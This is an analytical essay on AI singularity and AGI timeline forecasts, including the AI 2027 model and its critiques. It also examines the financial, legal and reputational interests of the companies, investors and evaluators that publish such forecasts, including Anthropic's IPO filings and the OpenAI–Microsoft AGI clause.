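The mathematician Brad Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. But the forecast had by then been failing for about a quarter of a century. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994, half of what the formula required. The population was still above the forecast only because it had earlier grown faster than predicted. Comparing growth rates would have revealed the failure decades sooner than comparing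 populations.

The date passed with just over 8 billion people alive. Even if the curve reached infinity at the late end of the margin, in 2032, it would put the population in the tens of billions by now. The margin of 5.5 years assumed the curve was right, so it measured only how precisely the data fixed the date.

More people did produce more technology, but technology stopped producing ever faster population growth because families had fewer children as countries became richer. In *1960* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this cancelled a singularity that had been on course for centuries, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers without the need for more births. That would restore the feedback between population and technology, but it would not tell us when the singularity would arrive. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) finds a serious point in the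 joke, that the doubling time can't keep falling steadily, so some fundamental change must be coming. This was correct, and the change was a slowdown in growth.

### From computing prices to a count of papers

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains the best-known forecast of the singularity from a single trend. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, starting with the mechanical calculators of 1900. The doubling time fell from about three years early in the century to about one year at its end, so the curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic chart.

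Yet Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity. If successive doublings take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit. His "double exponential" follows roughly this pattern, so it has no final date, and he needed a threshold to set one. He put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and chose 2045 because the machines built in that year would have about a billion times the computing power of all human brains. At one doubling a year, a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by up to ten years. Like Vinge, he also had to assume that enough hardware would lead to the intelligence.

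*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking 2026 blog post by Cam Pedersen, fitted hyperbolas to five series: scores on the MMLU knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each series, Pedersen tried many dates for when the curve would reach infinity and looked for one that fitted better than the dates around it.

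Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four series, the fit kept improving as the date moved further away, because a hyperbola with a very distant date is almost a straight line. Fitting a date to those series would only return the latest date the program was allowed to try. When a reader found errors in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the forecast did not change because the scores had never affected it.

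Pedersen concluded that human excitement was accelerating while the machines improved steadily. The first claim fairly describes the fit, but the second is doubtful. Test scores and shares of code can't exceed 100%, so neither could follow a hyperbola, and the share of code had only two data points. Pedersen had also taken the logarithm of the text per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential improvement. The exercise still shows well how a search through several series can find a singularity in the one least related to machine intelligence.

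### How AI 2027 extended the time horizon

The most influential recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), combined a measured trend with a shrinking doubling time. In this scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates coding by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the quantitative model that accompanied the scenario.

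The forecast was for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". A company would have one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 AI agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

The simpler of their two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes for the best public model in March 2025. They estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 working months, while Eli Lifland put it at 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

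Lifland gave a 45% probability that the curve was exponential, 45% that it was superexponential and 10% that it was subexponential, or slower than exponential. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and in the subexponential case it took 10% more. The dates below follow from their central estimates, before any other adjustment.

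| Time for each doubling | Reaches 1.5 months (10 doublings) | Reaches 10 years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more than the last | March 2031 | March 2039 |
| Always 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% less than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The superexponential curve reaches infinity after 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, in December 2028, so it crosses every threshold before then. The disagreement about the threshold therefore matters much less. The two ends of Lifland's range differ by a factor of 14,400, and their dates are more than five years apart on the exponential curve but only 13 months apart on the superexponential one.

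The full model then added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which brought the dates forward again. They ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. Their second method started from the date when AI would master the RE-Bench research problems, and added time for harder conditions, such as working on huge codebases or without automatic feedback.

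| Forecast for a superhuman coder | Lifland: median (80% range) | Jurkovic: median (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
| RE-Bench method, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| Time horizon method, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | |
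| RE-Bench method, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | |

Three professional forecasters consulted for the project gave an overall median of 2033. The year in the title was earlier than most of the medians. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because the forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median later without moving the peak. But many readers surely took the title for a central estimate.

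The May revision came a month after publication, in response to feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic say it lengthened the timelines "noticeably but not greatly". For the time horizon method, it moved Lifland's median by two years and the end of his range by 13 years.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, mainly of its superexponential curve. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, covers the objections and the replies to them.

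titotal's most striking objection was that the date of infinity does not depend on how capable AI is now. If the starting horizon had been 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, the superexponential curve would still have reached infinity in December 2028. It would have passed Lifland's 10-year threshold only about eight months later than before. On the exponential curve, the same change costs more than 13 years.

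The AI Futures Project replied that nobody should change the horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. This is right. Following the curve back to 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and from that starting point the curve takes about 163 years to reach infinity. This avoids the absurd result, but the reply doesn't establish whether doublings do get easier, or by how much.

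The group gave two reasons to think the trend will become faster than exponential. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because it wouldn't usually fail at any length. METR's original paper made the same point. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that long tasks depend on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one task to another. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should then take less new learning than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

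Both reasons are plausible, but neither gives a date. The horizon could grow exponentially for another 20 years before shooting up, and the group accepts that this is conceivable. Lifland estimated *r* by comparing the difficulty of different steps by intuition, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He got an *r* of about 0.93 when he compared the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks, and about 0.7 when he compared the step from 1 to 4 weeks with the step from 1 to 4 years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months in the first case and 15 months in the second.

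titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past, and it did so badly. AI Futures Project traced this to a coding error. The model was meant to start with AI making research 1.1 times as fast and end with it making research 8.5 times as fast. Halfway along, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting this alone delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, together with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

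With the error corrected, the superexponential curve fitted the past fairly well. The group admits that this was largely luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication. It also concedes that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend did not come from the forecasting model and contained a separate mistake. The curve on that graph was higher in 2025 than the forecasting model's central path, so new AI models that scored near the curve were further ahead of the forecast than they appeared on the graph.

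The group paid titotal $500 and kept the disputed curve. By the time of his interview for AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at about 90%, up from 45%. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 rather than, say, 2053. Lifland answered that the shape was very hard to set and called this one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with the threshold.

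### A forecast less sensitive to the curve

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the new model put the main milestones about three years later, with superintelligence in 2034. The new model measures progress against effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency, so the trend slows if investment slows. It also replaces the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the Automated Coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

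Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including the disagreement about superexponential growth. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

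In the simple version, the uplift's excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date at May 2028. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the date would be only about three months earlier, because so few doublings remain.

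The starting value is now the weak point. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible figure, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, raising the starting value from 1.04 to 4 moves the date from the spring of 2030 to September 2027.

A third method extended AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

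### The record so far

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They later raised the figure to about 75%, at which nine months of the scenario take a year. They were grading their own work, but they averaged the results cautiously, since counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% in the original grading.

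By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. AI Futures Project considered the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the scenario. But the scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and that had not happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was predicting a rise in public attention to AI, since a survey showed no rise.

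New data have also partly tested the disputed curve. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 5 hours in November 2026, and the superexponential curve gives about 12. METR's November result was about 40 hours at 50% success, which at the usual ratio between the two horizons implies 4 to 8 hours at 80%. That favours the exponential. However, the reported doubling time of 3.6 months is between the exponential's 4.5 months and the 2.5 months the superexponential curve would have reached by then. METR had also changed its tasks, and these simple curves leave out any speed-up from AI doing research, so twenty months of new data have not settled which curve is right.

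The forecast has nevertheless moved again. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. A company with such a system would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. This is a harder milestone than automated coding, and until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

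Their reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the estimate is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, even though most of the measures graded in August were behind it. The new date therefore depends much more on one estimate for one company than on the shape of the time horizon curve.

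## What do the publishers of timelines stand to gain or lose?

The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward because of an estimate from inside Anthropic, which was about to go public. METR published the estimate on 5 November, and two weeks later Anthropic and its founders sold about $81 billion of shares. Investors who believe that AI research is speeding up will probably pay more for a company that leads it. But the same belief could prompt a government to restrict that company, or a customer to wait for the next model. Most publishers of timelines have competing interests like these, so it takes some work to establish which date would suit them.

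### The engine behind the chart

Translated's interests are unusually easy to trace, because it described its products in the same texts as its forecasts. In 2022 the company credited its most recent data to ModernMT, the engine it sells, and told clients that better engines would give them cleaner text for the same money. At the time, a machine translation had about 5 errors per thousand words after two professional reviews. Once machines matched top translators, the same reviews would leave 2. Translated sells both professional and machine translation, and it predicted that demand would soon rise at least tenfold for the first and at least a hundredfold for the second.

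Translated had also raised money to expand. When it launched Lara in November 2024, it mentioned a $30 million investment led by the private investment house Ardian in 2021, the year before the forecast. A company with new investors has good reason to present its market as about to grow, though there is no sign that Ardian asked for a forecast. By the launch, the forecast had also become a way to promote the product, because Translated tied its new date, 2025, to the release of a more powerful Lara. The company also repeated the tenfold and hundredfold estimates without mentioning how much of that growth had happened since 2022.

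An early date also carried a risk for Translated, which depends on freelancers to check its texts and supply the corrections that improve its engine. Freelancers who expect to lose their work may leave. The company told them, in the same text that announced the singularity was approaching, that machines would never replace humans and that paying for machine-processed words had raised translators' pay by 25% on average. Both messages can be true if demand grows enough. If checking a word takes 1 second instead of 2 and customers order ten times as many words, translators will have five times as many hours of work. If orders rise by only half, they will have a quarter less. At the threshold, however, the machine's text needs no correction, and many customers would presumably stop paying anyone to check it.

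### What an early date is worth to an AI company

The leading AI companies' largest interest is capital. On 10 November Anthropic offered its shares at $70 to $78, which would have valued it at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The final price was $83. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued 956.35 million of the 980 million shares and its seven cofounders sold the other 23.65 million. The cofounders therefore received about $2 billion before fees.

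Anthropic's founders kept far more shares than they sold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned or controlled 245 million shares before the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). If the share price moved 10% from the offer price, the value of his holding would change by about $2 billion. Jack Clark, who told the IMF that the singularity had begun, and Jared Kaplan, who argued against using perplexity as a yardstick for limiting AI, each owned more than 200 million shares.

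Anthropic also needs growth to pay its bills. Observer reports that it has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is more than its current revenue, which was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Either sales must rise quickly or investors must keep supplying money, and both are more likely if people expect rapid progress.

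In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. So when Anthropic forecasts that recursive self-improvement is near, it is also forecasting that its business plan will work.

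Suppliers have a similar stake. Anthropic planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to business partners, including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, which sell chips or computing. These suppliers profit from optimism both as shareholders and as sellers. But a stake doesn't determine what someone says in public. Nvidia's chief executive, for example, dismissed the talk of a singularity.

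The effect on customers is less clear. More than 1,900 of them paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the past year. A firm that expects Claude to improve quickly has a reason to build its systems around Claude now, but also a reason to avoid a long contract, since a rival's model might be better in six months.

A near date also helps with recruiting, because people like to work on something momentous and would rather own shares before it happens. In a report for the AI Now Institute, the technology journalist Brian Merchant quotes a November 2015 email in which Elon Musk wanted two versions of OpenAI's announcement, one that would appeal to the general public and a longer, more detailed one "for recruiting". OpenAI had no product then and was competing with Google for researchers, so its goal was much of what it could offer them.

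Companies also want things from governments. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both used public investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to help American firms win a race to AGI. It compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan, without getting the general advances in AI it wanted. AI companies also lobby directly, and Anthropic reported $1.56 million in federal lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2026. Telling a government that AGI is near is risky for a company, though, because an official who thinks it is two years away might help with power plants or might decide to require a licence to train large models.

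### The contract that depended on AGI

For several years, declaring AGI could have changed what OpenAI and Microsoft owed each other. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that OpenAI said in 2019 it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is too vague for a contract worth billions. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had since agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, so a narrow but extremely profitable product could pass.

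Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). The companies then changed the terms twice. The table combines Fortune's account with the terms announced in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

| Period | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
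| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an independent expert panel | Ends OpenAI's revenue payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to confidential research methods |
| Since 27 April 2026 | No decision needed for the payments | Nothing in the payments, which run to 2030 up to a fixed total |

Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. At an illustrative revenue of $30 billion, that is $6 billion a year. Under the October terms, a confirmed declaration of AGI one year earlier would have saved OpenAI about that much and cost Microsoft the same amount. The two partners therefore had direct and opposing financial interests in the date of AGI, though the expert panel limited OpenAI's ability to act on its interest.

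The April agreement removed this financial interest by making the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. When Sam Altman agreed in July that the singularity had begun, his remark therefore had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft, though it might have mattered to Microsoft a year earlier.

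### Forecasts under securities law

Under American securities law, a forecast is not fraudulent merely because it turns out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields a listed company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove the speaker knew the statement was false.

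This protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Investors who buy in an offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving intent to deceive. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. An AGI date in Anthropic's prospectus would have exposed the company to more legal risk than the same date in a report to shareholders a year after listing.

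A company preparing to go public therefore has good reason to describe dangers at length and avoid naming dates. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may also ask a company to substantiate its business claims before it lists. Publicity before an offering is also restricted. Anthropic announced its confidential filing in June under Rule 135, which allows only a short notice with basic facts.

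Outside a prospectus, the general ban on securities fraud still applies, but courts usually dismiss vague enthusiasm as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. Musk's statement that "we have entered the singularity" would probably count as puffery. A forecast with a metric, a threshold and a date is easier to prove misleading, especially if the company holds data that contradict it. Cautious companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer claims that nobody can test.

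Regulators have punished exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges of making false statements about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who put in more than $42 million. They alleged that he had credited AI with purchases that contract workers were completing by hand. These cases concerned what a product did at the time, which investigators could check against the company's records. None concerned a forecast of when AGI would arrive. To bring such a case, a prosecutor would have to show that the forecaster did not believe the forecast or had hidden evidence against it.

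### Reasons to prefer a late date

Leaders of large technology companies have often played down powerful AI, and an obvious reason is to avoid regulation. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* recounts a 2014 meeting where Mark Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. Google, OpenAI and Meta later opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work".

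Those remarks are more about how dangerous AGI is than about when it will arrive. A person can expect AGI next year and think it perfectly safe. But the two are connected in politics, because a legislator has little reason to act quickly on a danger that is thirty years away.

Liability gives companies another reason for restraint. Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm its product caused. A firm that has published a forecast of AI able to break into hospital networks by 2027 would struggle to argue in 2028 that such an attack was unforeseeable. The prospectus creates a similar difficulty, because omitting a serious risk can create as much liability as exaggerating a benefit. The State of AI observed that rules on risk disclosure assume the worst outcome for investors is financial loss, and that there is no settled language for a risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz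 complains that Anthropic mentioned that risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic's public warnings have nonetheless drawn the opposite accusation. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as dangerously good. Days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development, provided its global peers agreed. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve. A real slowdown would reduce Anthropic's sales, which counts against the accusation. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. A slowdown that bound every company would hurt Anthropic much less than a unilateral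 one, and might protect its position from rivals that are catching up.

### Anthropic's threshold

A company's own safety policy can also discourage it from acknowledging rapid progress. Anthropic once pledged to stop training a model that had reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and an executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer halt a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as capable.

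The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. For the second route, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling each researcher's productivity, because progress also depends on factors such as computing power.

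Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice in 15 days.

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

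The last of these filings also contained the first price range for the shares, so investors learned on the same day what Anthropic hoped to charge and that it expected AI to double the pace of its research. The forecast could be read as a sales pitch, particularly since the company didn't specify which future models it had in mind or when it expected them. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. This doesn't contradict the filing, which was about future models. But outsiders can't check the forecast, which is the more exciting of the two statements.

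The circumstances also support a more innocent reading. A company that expects a serious hazard and leaves it out of its prospectus risks lawsuits, so lawyers may have wanted the sentence more than salespeople did. Anthropic put it among warnings that people could lose track of how its research works. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news page, where a marketing department would have wanted one. Restrictions on publicity before an offering could also explain its absence.

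Anthropic's admission would be easier to believe if making it had seriously hurt the company. Under the earlier pledge, meeting a threshold could have obliged it to stop training. Now it plans to record critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, carry out security research and alignment assessments, and publish reports for outside review. These duties take real work, but they don't stop the company from building or selling models, so the admission is only weak evidence of candour. The weaker duties do help readers of timelines, because they give Anthropic less reason to hide an acceleration. METR thought the company's August risk report had understated one, when Anthropic was still reporting a factor below 2.

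### Investors, rivals and evaluators

Some investors bet on the timelines they publish. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He told readers that he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI and that its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe. Their investment gives them a financial interest in the singularity beyond Stripe's sales to AI companies.

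Investing in line with a forecast is only some evidence that the forecaster believes it. They could lose money if they are badly wrong, but shares can also make a profit long before the forecast date. An investor who buys at $100 can sell at a profit if a persuasive essay helps raise the price to $130, whether or not AGI ever arrives. A wager that paid only if AGI existed by the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence of what the forecaster believed.

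Sceptics have things to sell as well. Logrus Global competes with the company whose forecast it attacked, and RWS sells services that address the grammatical failures it reported. Yann LeCun, who disputed Musk's announcement of superintelligence, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing systems that learn how the physical world works, as an alternative to today's language models. The case for his company would be much weaker if language models were about to reach superintelligence. But he had made the same criticisms for years at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so his opinion more likely led him to found the company than the reverse.

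Independent evaluators depend on the companies they examine. METR discloses that AI companies have given it free access to models and free computing credits, though it does not take payment from them for its evaluations. A company annoyed by a report could offer less access next time. METR also needs a reputation for independence, without which its reports would be useless, and it relies on donations, which alarming results may well attract. These pressures conflict, and it is hard to tell from outside which is strongest. Anthropic's February policy called for outside reviewers "free of major conflicts of interest". That wording allows for lesser conflicts, which are hard to avoid because almost anyone able to review unreleased models needs the developer's cooperation.

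Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, also makes the mathematics test FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Epoch apologised and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier. OpenAI's access didn't prove the score was wrong, but readers had lacked a fact they needed to judge it.

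### Is AGI talk a marketing strategy?

Some critics think these interests explain why people talk about AGI at all. The AI Now Institute argues that placing AGI always just ahead has a "market-preserving function", because it keeps money flowing into the chips and data centres that large companies already control. It also makes other objections seem minor. If AGI will solve climate change, the argument goes, nobody should worry about the electricity used to build it. The institute cites an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026, but it shows that the companies were more confident than many researchers at the time.

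In his history of OpenAI, Merchant recounts that when Altman was asked in 2019 how the company would make money, he replied that he had no idea. Altman had made a "soft promise to investors" that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. In Merchant's view, the story of AGI took the place of a business model. Merchant also writes that the field's name came out of fundraising. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study.

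*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a more theoretical account. "Deep hype" consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check these promises, so they can attract investment for far longer than ordinary hype, which fades when something promised soon fails to appear. Venture capital suits such promises because it funds companies that have no profits yet in the hope of enormous growth.

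The idea that AGI talk serves to keep expectations alive fits Altman's gradual singularity much better than a single-metric forecast, which can visibly fail. Translated, for example, promised a language singularity within fourteen months, which would have been a strange choice if the only purpose were to keep expectations alive.

The main reply to the marketing thesis is that many of these people held their beliefs before they had anything to sell. Obsolete points out that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed. It also surveyed the heads of the largest technology companies at the end of 2024 and found that only Musk said outright that AI might cause human extinction. If such warnings were good for business, one would expect more of these executives to make them.

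That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Apple and Amazon already had enormous sales of other things, while OpenAI and Anthropic depended on what investors thought their future models would do. The same message could therefore help one group and hurt the other. The early statements are also ambiguous. Merchant notes that in May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if someone was going to develop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman may have feared a monopoly over a dangerous technology, or wanted to beat a competitor, and quite possibly both. Obsolete itself observes that Altman and Amodei became more cheerful in public as their companies grew, which suggests that business affected at least what they chose to emphasise.

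In December 2009, the year before he cofounded DeepMind, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that his most likely year for roughly human-level AGI was 2025, and that the average of his estimates was 2028. He said he had been predicting 2025 for about ten years. He can't have made that forecast to sell a product or raise a share price. But people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to found companies to build it, and investors are more likely to fund them than people who expect it to take a century. The leaders of AI companies could therefore be sincere and still, as a group, expect AGI much earlier than other well-informed people do.

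## Is there evidence that interests bias forecasts?

AI developers tend to expect AGI sooner than other people do. A commenter on the essay *The case for AGI by 2030* gave the usual explanation, that company heads are "outrageously motivated" to state short timelines. But companies can also predict early dates out of honest optimism, or because the people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to join them.

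### Exaggeration, optimism and selection

A company's early forecast may be an exaggeration, as when an executive privately expects AGI in 2035 but announces 2029, or it may be sincere optimism, as when the executive expects AGI in 2029 because the company's own plans look so promising. Selection can produce the same early date even if nobody exaggerates and nobody's judgement changes. Suppose 1,000 researchers expect AGI in years spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, with an average of 2050. If the 250 who expect it before 2040 all join AI companies, the average inside the companies is 2035 and the average outside is 2055. The two groups then differ by 20 years, and the outsiders' average is itself five years later than the average for the whole field.

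To tell these causes apart, a researcher would need to know what the same people said in private and what they said before they had a stake.

| Cause | Private date compared with public date | What happens when the person joins a company |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | Later | Only the public date moves earlier |
| Optimism | The same | Both dates move earlier |
| Selection | The same | Neither moves, because both were already early |

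Few people in AI have left a good enough record of forecasts to test whether gaining a financial interest changed their timelines. Shane Legg predicted AGI around 2025 long before he cofounded DeepMind, which fits the idea that people who already expect AGI soon are the ones who start AI companies. Elon Musk's forecasts also fit. In July 2020, after leaving OpenAI and before founding his own AI company, xAI, he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In April 2024, when he had xAI to finance, he predicted 2025 or early 2026. His expected date had barely moved, so founding xAI can't explain his short timeline. However, he ran Tesla throughout, and its promise of self-driving cars may have given him a financial interest in optimistic AI forecasts.

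People can be too optimistic about their own work without any financial motive. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. People who predicted how long somebody else would take did not show the same bias. An AI company forecasting its own research is in the students' position, so it could be more optimistic than an outside forecaster for the same reason.

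Selection can also affect which forecasts get reported, since a journalist is more likely to report "AGI by 2027" than "AGI by 2060". *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, names only two plausible and substantial biases towards early dates: optimists become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

### A spreadsheet error about experts

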